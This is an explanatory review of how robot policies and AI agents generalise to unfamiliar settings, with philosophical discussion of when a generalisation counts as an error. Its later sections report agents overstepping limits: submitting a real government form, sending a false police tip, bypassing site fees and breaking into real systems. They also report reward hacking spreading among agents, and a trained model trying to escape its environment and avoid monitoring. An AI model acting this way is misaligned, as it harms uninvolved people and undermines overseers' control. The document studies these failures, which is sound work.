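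Figure also trained four models on increasing amounts of Index data, the largest amount being eight times the smallest. Error in predicting held-out actions fell so regularly with more data that results from the smaller runs predicted the error of the largest to four decimal places. It is unclear how far success in homes would follow the same pattern, because Simchowitz and colleagues' simulations showed that prediction error can fall while performance in use gets worse.

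The robot succeeded partly by correcting its own mistakes. It stepped back to reposition itself, changed its stance, or walked around the bed to fix a badly made fold. It still failed in 44% of trials. Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* notes Figure's own caution that general humanoid robotics remains unsolved.

### A shirt on an unfamiliar arm

A movement that suits one robot may not suit another, and even switching arms on the same robot can reduce performance. In MESA's two-armed tests, policies performed fairly well when a task moved to the other arm or a handover changed direction, but much worse when the other arm had to operate a jointed object, which requires precise contact.

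Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, tested larger differences between bodies. π0.7 is a later vision-language-action model from Physical Intelligence, with about five billion parameters. Its developers attribute much of its ability to longer prompts. Besides the overall task, a prompt can include:

- the next step in words, such as "open the fridge door";
- pictures of how the scene should look a few seconds later, which a separate image-generating model produces while the robot works;
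- notes on how long the attempt takes, how good it is on a scale of 1 to 5, and whether it contains a mistake;
- a label for the type of command, which can specify either the joints or the gripper's position.

The notes describe what happened in each recording during training, but when the robot is in use, the developers always ask for quality 5, no mistakes and a fast attempt. The model can therefore learn from slow or failed attempts without reproducing them. A policy trained without information about which recordings were good would tend to mix good and bad behaviour, just as averaging two routes around a fruit bowl can send the arm through it. Ai and colleagues tested this on laundry folding. As they added worse recordings, models trained with the notes kept improving, while models trained without the notes could get worse.

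Most of the folding data came from small, light robots with two arms. Ai and colleagues tested π0.7 on a pair of UR5e arms, which are longer and much heavier, and for which they had collected no folding data. The model folded a T-shirt in 80% of trials. Ten experienced operators, who controlled the same arms remotely and had never folded a shirt with them, succeeded in 80.6%.

π0.7 did not simply copy the movements from the smaller robots. There, operators often tilted the gripper to press the cloth against the table, but on the larger arms π0.7 gripped it from straight above. In RADAR's terms this is probably behavioural generalisation, since a recorded folding sequence for the small robots wouldn't suit the large ones. However, the UR5e arms themselves were not new to the model, because it had learned other tasks with them. It may have taken the steps of folding from one robot and a suitable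 grip from the other.

Performance also depended on how similar the robots' bodies were. Even π0.5 could set a table well on another kind of robot when several kinds had supplied data for that task. It did very poorly when all the data for a task came from the UR5e arms and the test used the smaller robot, though π0.7 still did well.

### The air fryer

π0.7 could carry out some short tasks on request although nobody had deliberately collected data for them, such as pressing the plunger of a French press or wiping a pair of headphones. Longer tasks were too hard. The robot couldn't cook a sweet potato in an air fryer when someone simply asked it to, but it could load the potato when a person coached it with instructions such as "pick up the sweet potato" and "open the air fryer".

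Ai and colleagues then used the coaching instructions to train a high-level policy that instructs π0.7 automatically. The robot did about as well with this policy as with a live coach, and nobody had to steer its arms to produce new training data. But during coaching, a person decided which steps to take and when, and the high-level policy learned from those examples. The success is therefore evidence that π0.7 can apply its movements to a new task, but not that it can plan one.

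Critics have questioned how new the movements were. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* reports that the company found two episodes in its training data in which a robot closes an air fryer, along with some from DROID, a public dataset recorded with a different arm. In DROID footage, that arm opens an air fryer's drawer and puts a bottle inside. The Decoder considers this very close to loading a sweet potato, and compares the problem to testing language models on questions their training data included. Physical Intelligence calls the episodes "quite different" from what its mobile robot did.

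Ai and colleagues concede that they can't say definitively which tasks are unseen, because their dataset is so varied that a related skill may appear under another label or as an incidental part of another task. But they regard "remixing" familiar skills as the essence of compositional generalisation, the ability to build new behaviour from known parts. They argue that it makes little practical difference whether a behaviour is truly new or a new mixture of familiar skills.

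The source of the robot's success may not matter to someone who only wants the potato cooked, but it matters much more to someone who wants to know which appliance the robot could handle next. If the robot relied on the DROID episodes, it may fail with an appliance that no dataset includes. If it relied on a general ability to use drawers and handles, it has a better chance. Retraining the model without any air-fryer episodes would help settle which explanation is right.

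In a broader experiment of this kind, Ai and colleagues removed the 20% of their training data with the most varied tasks. π0.7 then did much worse on new short tasks than when they removed a random 20%. Variety clearly helps, but the experiment doesn't show which recordings π0.7 needed for the air fryer task.

In another test, the developers asked π0.7 to move food from a microwave to a fridge. They had only recorded robots moving food the other way, so a robot that repeated the usual pattern would fail. π0.7 did much better than earlier models, but only with the generated pictures. Across the experiments, its success rate was often above 90% on familiar tasks and between 60% and 80% on new tasks or new pairings of task and robot.

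### Replaying recorded movements

With few demonstrations, a policy may not recombine skills at all. He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Diffusion Policies*, argue that diffusion policies, which refine random noise into a movement, memorise the recorded action sequences and replay the one that goes with the most similar training image. They trained such a policy to grasp a cup, using 30 demonstrations with the cup in a different place each time. They then measured how closely the policy's movements matched the recordings:

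similarity = 1 − (distance from the movement to the nearest recording) / (distance between that recording and the next nearest)

An exact replay of a recording scores 1, and a movement halfway between two recordings scores 0.5. If the two recordings are 4 cm apart on average and the new movement is 0.2 cm from the nearer one, it scores 0.95.

When the cup stood in a position from training, the score was close to 1. This isn't strong evidence of replay, because the recorded movement was also the correct one. Placing the cup between training positions is a better test, since a policy that generalised would blend the neighbouring movements. In those positions, the policy instead closely followed one of the four nearest recordings.

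A policy can still grasp the cup by replaying a recorded movement. If the gripper opens 3 cm wider than the cup, a recorded reach works as long as the cup is within 1.5 cm of its original position on either side. The policy also receives new images after each short sequence of actions, so it can switch to a better recording. This may look like interpolation even though the policy is only replaying recordings.

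He and colleagues also replaced the view from one camera with a picture of a cat or a dog, and the policy still produced a movement close to a recording. This is less surprising given that a second camera on the robot's wrist still showed the real scene and the cup stood in a position from training. In two of the seven altered scenes, however, the policy replayed the wrong recording. With unfamiliar images, it seemed to fall back on the same one or two movements.

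Kang and colleagues' results suggest that a policy trained with squared error would fall back on an average movement when given a meaningless image. A diffusion policy can represent several movements without averaging them, so its fallback can be a complete reach that looks purposeful. Someone watching the robot might then be unable to tell that the image was meaningless.

To test whether replay is enough for the task, He and colleagues built a policy that is explicitly a lookup table. It finds the stored observation most similar to the current one and replays the actions that followed. In familiar positions, both this policy and the diffusion policy succeeded in every trial, but the lookup table used 0.34% of the diffusion policy's computing time. This shows that success at a small task is not evidence of generalisation, though it doesn't prove that the two policies work the same way internally.

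The paper links replay to the amount of training data. In a simple example, a large network was trained to produce points along the outline of a star. With 20 training points, it produced little except those points, but with 100,000 it produced the whole outline. The paper expects policies trained on larger datasets to generalise more, but considers this still beyond the state of the art in 2025.

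π0.7 learned from far more data and generates movements by a closely related method. Replaying a whole recording can't explain how it folded a shirt on the UR5e arms, because nobody had recorded one being folded on them. It could still have replayed shorter pieces, such as a grasp from another task, and joined them in a new order. Recall and recombination are therefore compatible. A policy with little data may have to replay whole reaches, while one with more may use shorter pieces or blend them into movements that nobody recorded.

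Whether a model blends movements from many recordings or closely follows one depends on how many recordings resemble the present situation, so the total amount of data is an unreliable guide. For example, a model might have seen thousands of shirts but only a handful of air fryers. It could then blend movements when folding a shirt, yet closely follow one recording when closing an air fryer. Applying He and colleagues' similarity score to π0.7's air fryer attempts would give some evidence about how the model succeeded.

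### A general model with ready-made skills

MESA suggests that a general model can recognise objects that a robot policy does not, but moves less skilfully. *HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, 2026) divides the work accordingly. A general vision-language model, GPT Astra, chooses the actions, and a Unitree G1 humanoid robot carries them out using ready-made skills, such as walking to a place, picking up an object, putting it down and opening a drawer.

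In a new kitchen, the system works as follows:

1. The robot explores. Astra chooses where it should go, and the robot records video and measures distances.
2. Astra uses the recordings to build a simulated copy of the room, which helps it keep track of things that are out of view.
3. A person gives an instruction, such as to gather the coffee bags and throw away the spoiled cartons.
4. Astra chooses a skill and a target. The skill can correct small errors or try again, and Astra receives the outcome before choosing the next one.

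In one demonstration, the robot tidied the kitchen by following that instruction. In another, a person said they had forgotten their medicine, which was out of sight. Astra found the right drawer in the stored images, and the robot opened it and brought the medicine. Neither task needed training data from the kitchen or further policy learning. These two demonstrations show that the approach can work, but not how often it succeeds.

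HomeBody's kitchen was new in a weaker sense than Figure's 30 homes, because the robot could explore it before starting work. Exploring first is a sensible way to reduce the need for extrapolation when there is time for it, but it doesn't make the robot's movements any more general. The robot opens a drawer by hooking the handle and walking backwards. Some drawers have no handle and open with a push. Astra may be able to explain how these work, but someone would have to add another skill before the robot could open one.

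## How language-model agents behave in unfamiliar environments

A language-model agent that controls a robot, such as GPT-6.1-Sol in MESA, may identify the right object and still drop it. Clumsiness matters much less on a computer, so it is easier to test there whether an agent can succeed in surroundings its training did not include. A separate question is whether the agent applies its instructions to new cases as their writers intended. In 2026, one language model overtook typical human players at unfamiliar games, and another submitted a real government form when it should only have filled in a practice copy.

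### Games that come without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) is a set of 135 small computer games made to test how agents learn in new surroundings. The player sees a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell, but is not told what the keys do or what counts as winning. A language model receives only a short prompt telling it that it is playing a game and should win. The model has to find out the rules by acting, then combine them in later, harder levels.

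The designers left out letters, numbers, pictures of real things and conventions such as green for "go", so knowledge from elsewhere helps little. They also tried to make the games unlike one another, and considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate solutions. Only 25 games are public, and the designers deliberately made the 110 private ones work differently. Ten members of the public tried each game, and it qualified only if at least two completed it without having seen it before.

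The score depends on how many actions the agent needs:

level score = (actions a typical successful person took / actions the agent took)²

If a person took 10 actions, an agent that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 50 scores 4%. Later levels count for more, and in a game with five levels, the first contributes one fifteenth of the total. An agent that matched people on the first level of every game and got no further would therefore score 6.7%. When the benchmark launched in March 2026, the best of four leading models, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%.

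Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose quickly. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% on private games with the standard setup and 99.9% with a setup suited to OpenAI's models. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% and 100% with the same two setups, according to ARC Prize figures that the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). His *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) reports a score of 79% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 with the standard setup.

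### Why the setup matters so much

The setups differ in their harness, the program that passes game frames to the model and the model's actions back to the game. The harness also determines how much of the game's history the model receives. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness discarded the private reasoning of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, after every move, and dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised long records instead of cutting them, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

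Neither change gave the model any information about the games. Playing doesn't alter a model's weights, so what it learns about a game exists only in the record it carries from move to move. If a harness deletes part of that record, the agent loses part of what it has learned. ARC Prize now uses a standard harness that lets the model choose which notes to keep, and an adapted one that preserves its reasoning automatically. Across its reasoning-effort settings, GPT-6 Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7% with the standard harness and at least 96.7% with the adapted one.

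The standard harness is also unfamiliar to the models. OpenAI trains its models with their earlier reasoning available, so a model that has to rely on its own notes faces a distribution shift in how it works as well as a new game. ARC Prize believes a future general AI should cope with this, while OpenAI recommends testing models under the conditions in which people use them. The 100% score is better evidence of whether GPT-6.2 Astra can learn such games, because the 70.3% score also reflects how well it decides what to write down.

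Harnesses with built-in strategies can contain the designer's knowledge of the games. Before launch, the ARC Prize Foundation had researchers build harnesses around three public games, then tested them on the rest. In a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without such a harness and 97.1% with it, but in another game it scored 0% both times. The foundation concluded that success with these harnesses doesn't carry over to unseen games, though its examples suggest that it carries over to some games but not others.

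GPT-6 Astra's records give some idea of how it learned. It wrote compact notes on where objects were, how they affected one another and which moves to make next. In a separate test where it could run code, it wrote a program to find routes through a maze game. It later added programs for combat, for moving patrols and for comparing its predictions with what happened. These programs resemble the world models discussed earlier, except that the agent built them during the game and corrected them from feedback. With the adapted harness, it needed fewer actions than the median successful person on 96% of levels.

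How far this counts as extrapolation depends partly on the models' training, which outsiders can't inspect. *ARC-AGI-3* warns that a developer can generate millions of puzzles resembling a benchmark and train on them until the benchmark requires little adaptation. The foundation thinks this happened, deliberately or not, with the two earlier ARC benchmarks. Using private games that differ from the public ones makes this harder, though a model could still benefit from training on many other invented games. The games are also more forgiving than most real environments because they change only when the player acts, follow fixed rules, and allow many moves to be undone.

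### Training in one environment and testing in others

Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled test of transfer in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, using a much smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They trained it by reinforcement learning in one text environment and tested it in three others. In WebShop, the agent looks for a product that meets a request. In Sokoban, it pushes a box across a grid without getting it stuck. In ALFWorld, it does household tasks, and in SciWorld, it does similar but harder tasks in a laboratory.

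The model could hardly do anything in SciWorld at first, so the researchers began with supervised training on recorded attempts from every environment except Sokoban. They then ran reinforcement learning for 150 steps and repeated each experiment three times. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed.

| Reinforcement learning in | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | SciWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
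| No environment | 21.9 | 38.3 | 14.1 | 18.0 |
| ALFWorld | 82.5 (trained) | 30.5 | 9.8 | 10.0 |
| WebShop | 17.0 | 67.0 (trained) | 9.0 | 13.8 |
| Sokoban | 20.0 | 34.0 | 49.8 (trained) | 13.0 |
| SciWorld | 19.8 | 35.8 | 12.0 | 38.2 (trained) |

Every agent improved greatly in the environment where it trained and got worse in all the others, even similar ones. Training on household tasks in ALFWorld cut success in the similar SciWorld from 18.0% to 10.0%, while training on box-pushing cut it only to 13.0%. Liu and colleagues suggest that agents keep more of their ability in other environments when the training environment gives them plenty of text to sift through and requires long plans. Four environments are too few to establish this, so the team tested the effect of text directly.

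Researchers added irrelevant details to half of the training attempts, such as a kitchen monitor showing a random shopping page, without changing the tasks or rewards. The agent trained in WebShop then completed 25.8% of ALFWorld tasks, up from 17.0% without the added details and higher than before reinforcement learning. Its combined success in the other three environments rose by a third, compared with only 6% or 7% for agents trained in ALFWorld or Sokoban. Varying the simulated ground helped the walking robot in a similar way, by making it harder to rely on details that stay constant in training.

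The supervised stage had mixed effects. Training in Sokoban reduced success in WebShop by 56% without that stage, but by 11% when the recorded attempts had included WebShop. Those recordings did not include Sokoban, and training in WebShop then reduced success in Sokoban by 36%, whereas without the supervised stage it had risen slightly. For this small model, abilities lasted better when training had covered them, which is roughly what Hasson and colleagues' account of direct fit would predict.

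### Claude on real websites

An agent may succeed in a new environment in a way that nobody wanted. In October 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, a report on cases from its own testing and everyday work. Some involved websites of US government agencies. Anthropic judged that the real-world effects were minimal.

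Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that in most of these cases, Claude worked around an obstacle instead of stopping. When a university's analysis tool returned an error, one model exploited a flaw in the site's software to finish the calculation. In two other cases, Claude obtained public data without paying the required fee. Mint's *Anthropic's AI agents go rogue* describes an unreleased model that had to fill in a practice copy of a government form. Several times in the same evaluation, when the copy failed to open or the model accidentally closed it, the model submitted the real form on the government's website.

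In the best-known case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, one of which was a Philadelphia police appeal about an unsolved murder. On July 18, the model submitted a tip from someone who supposedly remembered seeing a person matching the description, although the page described no suspect. The police system marked the tip as spam, and it never reached investigators. Anthropic discovered it on September 28, and the police called the delay "unacceptable".

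The model's instructions ruled out some actions, such as logging in or giving personal information, but didn't mention submitting forms. An agent can generalise from such a list in at least two ways: it can treat everything not listed as allowed, or treat the listed items as examples of a wider rule against affecting other people. Most readers would choose the wider rule without noticing the choice. The listed cases alone don't determine which is right, as with Goodman's emeralds.

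The records show what the model submitted and what instructions it had, but not why it acted as it did. Based on the transcript, Anthropic thought Claude was probably making up sample content rather than trying to deceive anyone, but said further analysis might change this view. The Russian article *Anthropic рассказала как ИИ-агент отправлял ложные доносы в полицию* (2026) reports that the company also warned that a model's own explanations are not enough to establish its motives. The same caution applies to another case, in which Haiku 4.5 had clear instructions to stop before the final submission but submitted the form anyway, apparently because it expected one more confirmation page.

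### Cheating picked up from a teammate

Researchers can learn more about causes from experiments, because they can change one part of an agent's situation at a time. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments of this kind with about 20,000 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade tricks to pass this test and required the agent to report a task it couldn't complete. An agent counted as cheating if it used a forbidden trick to make the faulty test pass.

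Most experiments used the OpenAI model gpt-5.6-luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could read a record of one another's programs, which an automatic check had marked as accepted or rejected. Of the agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. However, models differed widely. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

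To see whether cheating would carry over, Vaid gave agents a second problem with an empty record:

| How the second problem arrived | Cheated after seeing an accepted cheat on the first problem | Cheated after an empty record on the first problem |
|---|---|---|
| In the same conversation | 70% | 32% |
| To a fresh agent with the first agent's notes | 39% | 32% |

The carry-over was therefore large within one conversation and mostly disappeared when a new agent took over. The models' weights never changed, so the influence must have come from the text in the agent's context. That text probably included both the agent's own earlier cheating and its teammate's, and the comparison can't separate their effects. The new task was also another programming problem with a faulty test, so the result doesn't show that cheating would spread to a different kind of work.

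Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the programs of six neighbours and one planted agent always cheated. The share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. When the networks moved to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so in this experiment repeated exposure to cheating did not create a general tendency to cheat.

### Context, habit or permission

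One explanation for the website incidents is that the agents lacked information about where they were. This explanation best fits some more serious cases that Anthropic examines in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). In four security exercises, evaluators told Claude models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet, and the models broke into real computer systems. According to Mint, in one case a model stopped its attack when it recognised that the target was a real organisation.

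The models also had evidence that the setting was real, but Anthropic found that they tended to disregard or misinterpret it. Behavior in a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, is harder to attribute to missing information. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the institute had deliberately turned on internet access and that Claude Mythos 5 exceeded the limits of the exercise in 9 of 43 runs. The institute later replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real, unrelated person. Its report *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) found that this did not reduce the rate of attacks.

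Another explanation is that training rewarded the agents for getting around obstacles. ITmedia's *Anthropic、Claudeの「逸脱」事例を受け安全対策を強化 報酬ハッキングの問題も指摘* reports that Anthropic reviewed the environments it used for reinforcement learning and found faults in over 10% of them, including ways to earn a reward without doing the task properly. Anthropic then deliberately trained a model in 80 environments where such cheating had occurred or seemed possible. In simulations, the model tried to escape its restricted environment, attack other systems and avoid monitoring. It had not behaved comparably before this training, and neither had the released models.

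This is good evidence that rewarded cheating can lead to harmful behaviour elsewhere, a possible case of goal misgeneralisation. It is weaker evidence about the incidents, because the experiment concentrated faults that ordinary training mixes with many sound environments. Anthropic doesn't regard rewarded cheating as the only cause. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports that the company is also extending its alignment training from coding to web search and computer use. This would make sense if good behaviour learned in coding doesn't reliably extend to websites.

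An agent may also know the relevant facts but misjudge what is permitted. Vaid's results support this most directly, since every agent had read the rule. When lone agents also read that code passing the visible tests would count as accepted, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 that had only an empty record. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed a teammate's acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. A warning from an honest agent worked much better before acceptance than after it. With the warning, 20% still cheated if the teammate's cheat carried no label, and 82% if it was marked as accepted.

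Permission can't explain all the cheating, even in that case. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected nearly all the cheats, yet 34% of the agents that then saw them also cheated. Vaid points out that a teammate's cheat also gives an agent a working solution to a problem that has no honest one. Agents may also have learned to treat acceptance as permission during training, when passing an automatic check often earned the reward.

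The practice form shows how hard it is to choose between these explanations after the fact. The model may not have treated the government's website as different from the copy, it may have learned that finishing is rewarded more than stopping, or it may have taken an instruction to fill in a form as permission to use the real one. Clearer labels, repaired training environments and an explicit rule to stop and report would each address a different cause. Anthropic has cut off live internet access in its internal evaluations, added tools that block such actions and begun to repair its training environments. With several measures in place, it will be hard to tell which cause mattered most if incidents become rarer.

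## When a generalisation counts as an error, and by whose standard

Claude Haiku 4.5's instructions didn't rule out submitting forms, but most people would still call its false tip to the Philadelphia police a mistake. Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus asked in 1988 whether this kind of judgement is about the system or only about what somebody expected of it.

### The argument from unexpected responses

Dreyfus and Dreyfus, in *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain*, considered a neural network that has learned from examples and then gives a response that nobody expected. One could say that it has failed to generalise. One could equally say that it has followed a different definition of the type all along, and that the difference has only now come to light. Spelled out, the argument runs as follows:

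1. To generalise is to give a new input the same output as earlier inputs of the same type.
2. Any set of examples fits more than one definition of the type.
3. The designer has one definition in mind and judges the network by it.
4. For any unexpected response, some other definition fits both the examples and the response.
5. The examples don't make the designer's definition more correct than this other one.
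6. An unexpected response is therefore a failure only by the designer's standard.

Dreyfus and Dreyfus compare this to intelligence tests that ask people to continue a sequence. After 1, 2, 4, the next number is 8 if each number doubles the last, and 7 if the steps grow by one. Such questions work only because most people share a sense of which answer is simple and reasonable.

Defining generalisation as "same type, same output" suits a program that sorts pictures better than an agent. Picking up a lemon ten centimetres further right takes a different movement, so a robot that gave every lemon the same output would fail to pick up most of them. The definition is easy to repair by referring instead to rules that link situations to actions, and a set of demonstrations fits many such rules too.

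Designers have a better reply to the claim that examples always leave the type open. They can build a network that can learn only certain generalisations, known as its hypothesis space, and then give it enough examples to rule out all but one. If the lemon robot's cameras saw no colour, it could not learn a rule about white plates. Dreyfus and Dreyfus accept that this works for toy problems. But they point out that much of human intelligence lies in generalising in ways that suit the context, and a network with a fixed list of options has only the intelligence its designer put there. A colour-blind robot would cope with blue plates, but it would also serve unripe lemons. Designers who give this reply also concede Dreyfus and Dreyfus's conclusion, since they choose the list themselves. Present-day networks have an inductive bias instead of a fixed list. That may explain why their responses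 surprise people less often than the argument would suggest, but it doesn't show which surprising responses are errors.

The designer also may not always have a definition in mind. A company that sells a robot to put towels away may never have thought about beach towels or dishcloths. In that case, a robot that puts a dishcloth in the bathroom hasn't departed from the designer's intention, because the designer had no intention about dishcloths.

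It is trivially true that some other definition always fits a network's responses. Even a robot that jerks its arm at random fits the type "situations in which this robot jerks its arm". If such a definition were enough, no network could ever fail to generalise. A useful description of what the network is doing must be simpler than a list of its responses and must predict new ones.

Finally, a response may be wrong by a standard other than the designer's definition or the examples. An animal that eats a poisonous berry because it looks like an edible one has made a mistake, regardless of what anyone intended.

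### Whether there is a fact about the type

Dreyfus and Dreyfus assume that the network followed some definite type, even if it wasn't the designer's. The philosopher Saul Kripke questioned the same assumption about people in a 1982 book on Ludwig Wittgenstein's remarks about rules. In his example, someone who has only added numbers below 57 works out 68 + 57 and answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" this person has always meant "quus", which gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. Since all the earlier answers fit both rules, the sceptic asks what fact makes it true that the person meant plus.

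Goodman's riddle about emeralds concerns which prediction the evidence supports. In Kripke's riddle, the sceptic claims that there is no fact about which rule a person was following in the first place. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) describes Kripke's riddle as a challenge to the idea that there are facts about what words mean or what thoughts are about.

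The obvious answer is that the person was disposed to say 125 all along. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* lists three problems with this answer:

- People are finite. Nobody lives long enough to add two sufficiently long numbers. The sceptic's point is that no disposition to give the right sum exists in such cases, not merely that it is unknown.
- People make systematic errors. Someone who regularly forgets to carry the one is disposed to give wrong sums, yet still means addition.
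- A disposition settles what a person will answer, whereas a rule settles what they should answer.

Finitude is less of a problem for an artificial network. If a game-playing network has fixed weights and no memory of earlier screens, it has a definite response to every possible screen, and the number of possible screens is finite. But this makes the other two problems worse. If the rule the network follows is whatever it does, then it never makes a mistake, even when it runs into a wall and stays there. To call anything a mistake, we have to attribute a simpler rule to the network and count some of its responses as departures from it, but the responses alone don't determine which rule to choose.

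On Kripke's reading, Wittgenstein accepts the paradox and offers a "sceptical solution", in which people are entitled to say that someone means addition if that person's answers agree with everyone else's often enough. For a network, the standard would then come from a shared practice rather than the designer's intention. Some philosophers find this evasive because it doesn't explain what makes an answer correct. An engineer can often manage without that explanation. To test between two particular rules that a network might be following, the engineer can build a situation in which they lead to different actions.

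### The coin and the wall

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward was 10 for reaching the coin. The agent trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 automatically generated levels, all with the coin at the far right, next to a wall. The researchers then moved the coin to random places that the agent could reach. The agent still avoided the hazards skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

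Langosco and colleagues use the term goal misgeneralisation for cases where an agent earns little reward in a new environment because it acts capably but appears to pursue a different goal from the intended one. An agent that falls into lava shows a failure of capability instead. The distinction matters because a capable agent with the wrong goal can bring about much worse results than a clumsy one.

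To make the distinction precise, they ask whether an agent's path is more probable if the agent is pursuing some goal or if it is a "device" that merely maps what is in front of it to a movement. They applied this test in a small grid world to a path that led efficiently to the place where the goal used to be. The probability that a goal-directed agent had produced it was 0.9999, compared with 0.07 for a path that wandered at random until it met a memorised route. They acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes impossible in complicated environments, but the test shows how to distinguish a different goal from a mere breakdown, which the example of the robot jerking its arm at random seemed to rule out.

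"Move right" and "go to the wall" both fitted the agent's behaviour, so the researchers made a wall that the agent could pass through. The agent reached this wall 114 times and ran through it to the right every time, which favours "move right". But the network's second output, the critic, estimates future reward and guides the training of the part that chooses movements. Its estimate was highest when the agent stood just to the left of the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference. Two parts of one network had therefore learned different substitutes for the coin, so there is no single answer to which substitute the network followed.

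In another experiment, an agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze. When it was tested with a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89% of the time. Langosco and colleagues say that this is goal misgeneralisation if the agent was meant to collect lines. Dreyfus and Dreyfus were pointing to this dependence on what the agent was meant to do. Nothing in the training showed whether colour or shape mattered, and an owner who wanted yellow objects would have been pleased with the result.

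### What later experiments found

More varied training often prevents the problem. In the original experiment, placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels made the agent much more likely to go for it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the work and found that an agent could find coins anywhere in a level after training with coins spread over the last fifth of it. There is no general rule for how much variety is enough, though. In a maze where the agent's task was to find cheese, Langosco and colleagues had to spread the cheese over quite a large region before the agent stopped heading for the usual corner.

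Success rates can be misleading about what an agent has learned to value. In *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent picked up the moved coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent did so in 55.50%. The small difference could come from the standard agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava, rather than from having partly learned to value coins. The same paper describes an agent that kept learning in the new levels without receiving any reward there. This agent went back for the coin in a situation where the standard agent stayed stuck.

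Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, explain why a few training examples that distinguish the intended goal from a proxy may not be enough. Suppose a mouse searches mazes for cheese, scoring between 0 and 1 in each, and the cheese lies away from its usual corner in 1% of training mazes. A mouse that always goes to the corner then falls short of the best possible average score by at most 0.01. Training is never perfect, and if it stops within 0.01 of the best score, it may produce this mouse. If the cheese is never in the corner after training, the mouse may fail every time. They prove only that this can happen, so their result is compatible with the large benefit of placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels.

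Their remedy changes the training objective. A second program searches for the mazes in which the mouse falls furthest short of the best possible score, and the mouse trains on those. If the mouse ignores the cheese, the program moves the cheese away from the corner. They prove that a policy within ε of the best possible result on this objective is also within ε of the best score under any mixture of mazes from the same collection. In their experiments, practical versions of the method resisted goal misgeneralisation better than ordinary training but didn't always prevent it. The method needs a reward that is correct in the unusual mazes, so somebody must first decide what the mouse should do there.

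Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tried to predict which goal an agent would pick up. They trained 108 agents to reach objects of a given colour and shape in mazes, most of them with one goal first and another afterwards. Each agent then faced 276 pairs of objects, including colours and shapes it had never seen. To check whether its choices were coherent, Brown and Young gave every object a score and assumed

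probability of choosing A over B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If A scores one point more than B, the agent should choose A over B 73% of the time. If B also scores one point more than C, the agent should choose A over C 88% of the time. Scores fitted to some of the pairs correctly predicted which object was chosen more often in 89.73% of the remaining pairs. Nothing in the training required such consistency, so this is good evidence that unexpected choices can follow a pattern simple enough to call a preference.

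The agents' preferences also reflected the order of training. Agents continued to value features of their first goal after training on the second, and if the two goals shared a feature, they learned less about the second goal's new features. These agents generally preferred shape to colour, whereas the agent in the yellow-line experiment had preferred colour. Knowing that a network learned from images is therefore not enough to predict which feature it will follow.

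### Five standards and a further demand

The coin agent has made an error if the standard is what its designers wanted. At least four other standards are available:

- By the outcome of the task, an action is an error if it doesn't bring about the result that the task calls for.
- By truth, an output is an error if it presents something as being the case that isn't.
- By selected function, a response is an error if it fails to have the effect for which evolution or training preserved that kind of response. The philosopher Ruth Millikan explains error in living things along these lines.
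- By the agent's own continued success, an action is an error if it makes the agent less able to keep itself going.

The last is the enactive standard. Rafiee and Sutton explain that a living thing has to maintain itself, so its dealings with the world can go well or badly for it without anyone setting a goal. They ask whether an artificial system can evaluate its own behaviour and, separately, whether the criteria are its own. A controller can measure its distance from a target, and a reinforcement-learning agent can evaluate a whole course of action by its later results, but someone else chose the target and wrote the reward. In their view, a language model does neither, because it needs outside signals to evaluate its outputs. That is too sweeping, since GPT-6 Astra wrote programs that compared its predictions about a game with what happened. It needed the game to supply the results, but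 an infant also needs to look into the well to learn that the toy isn't there.

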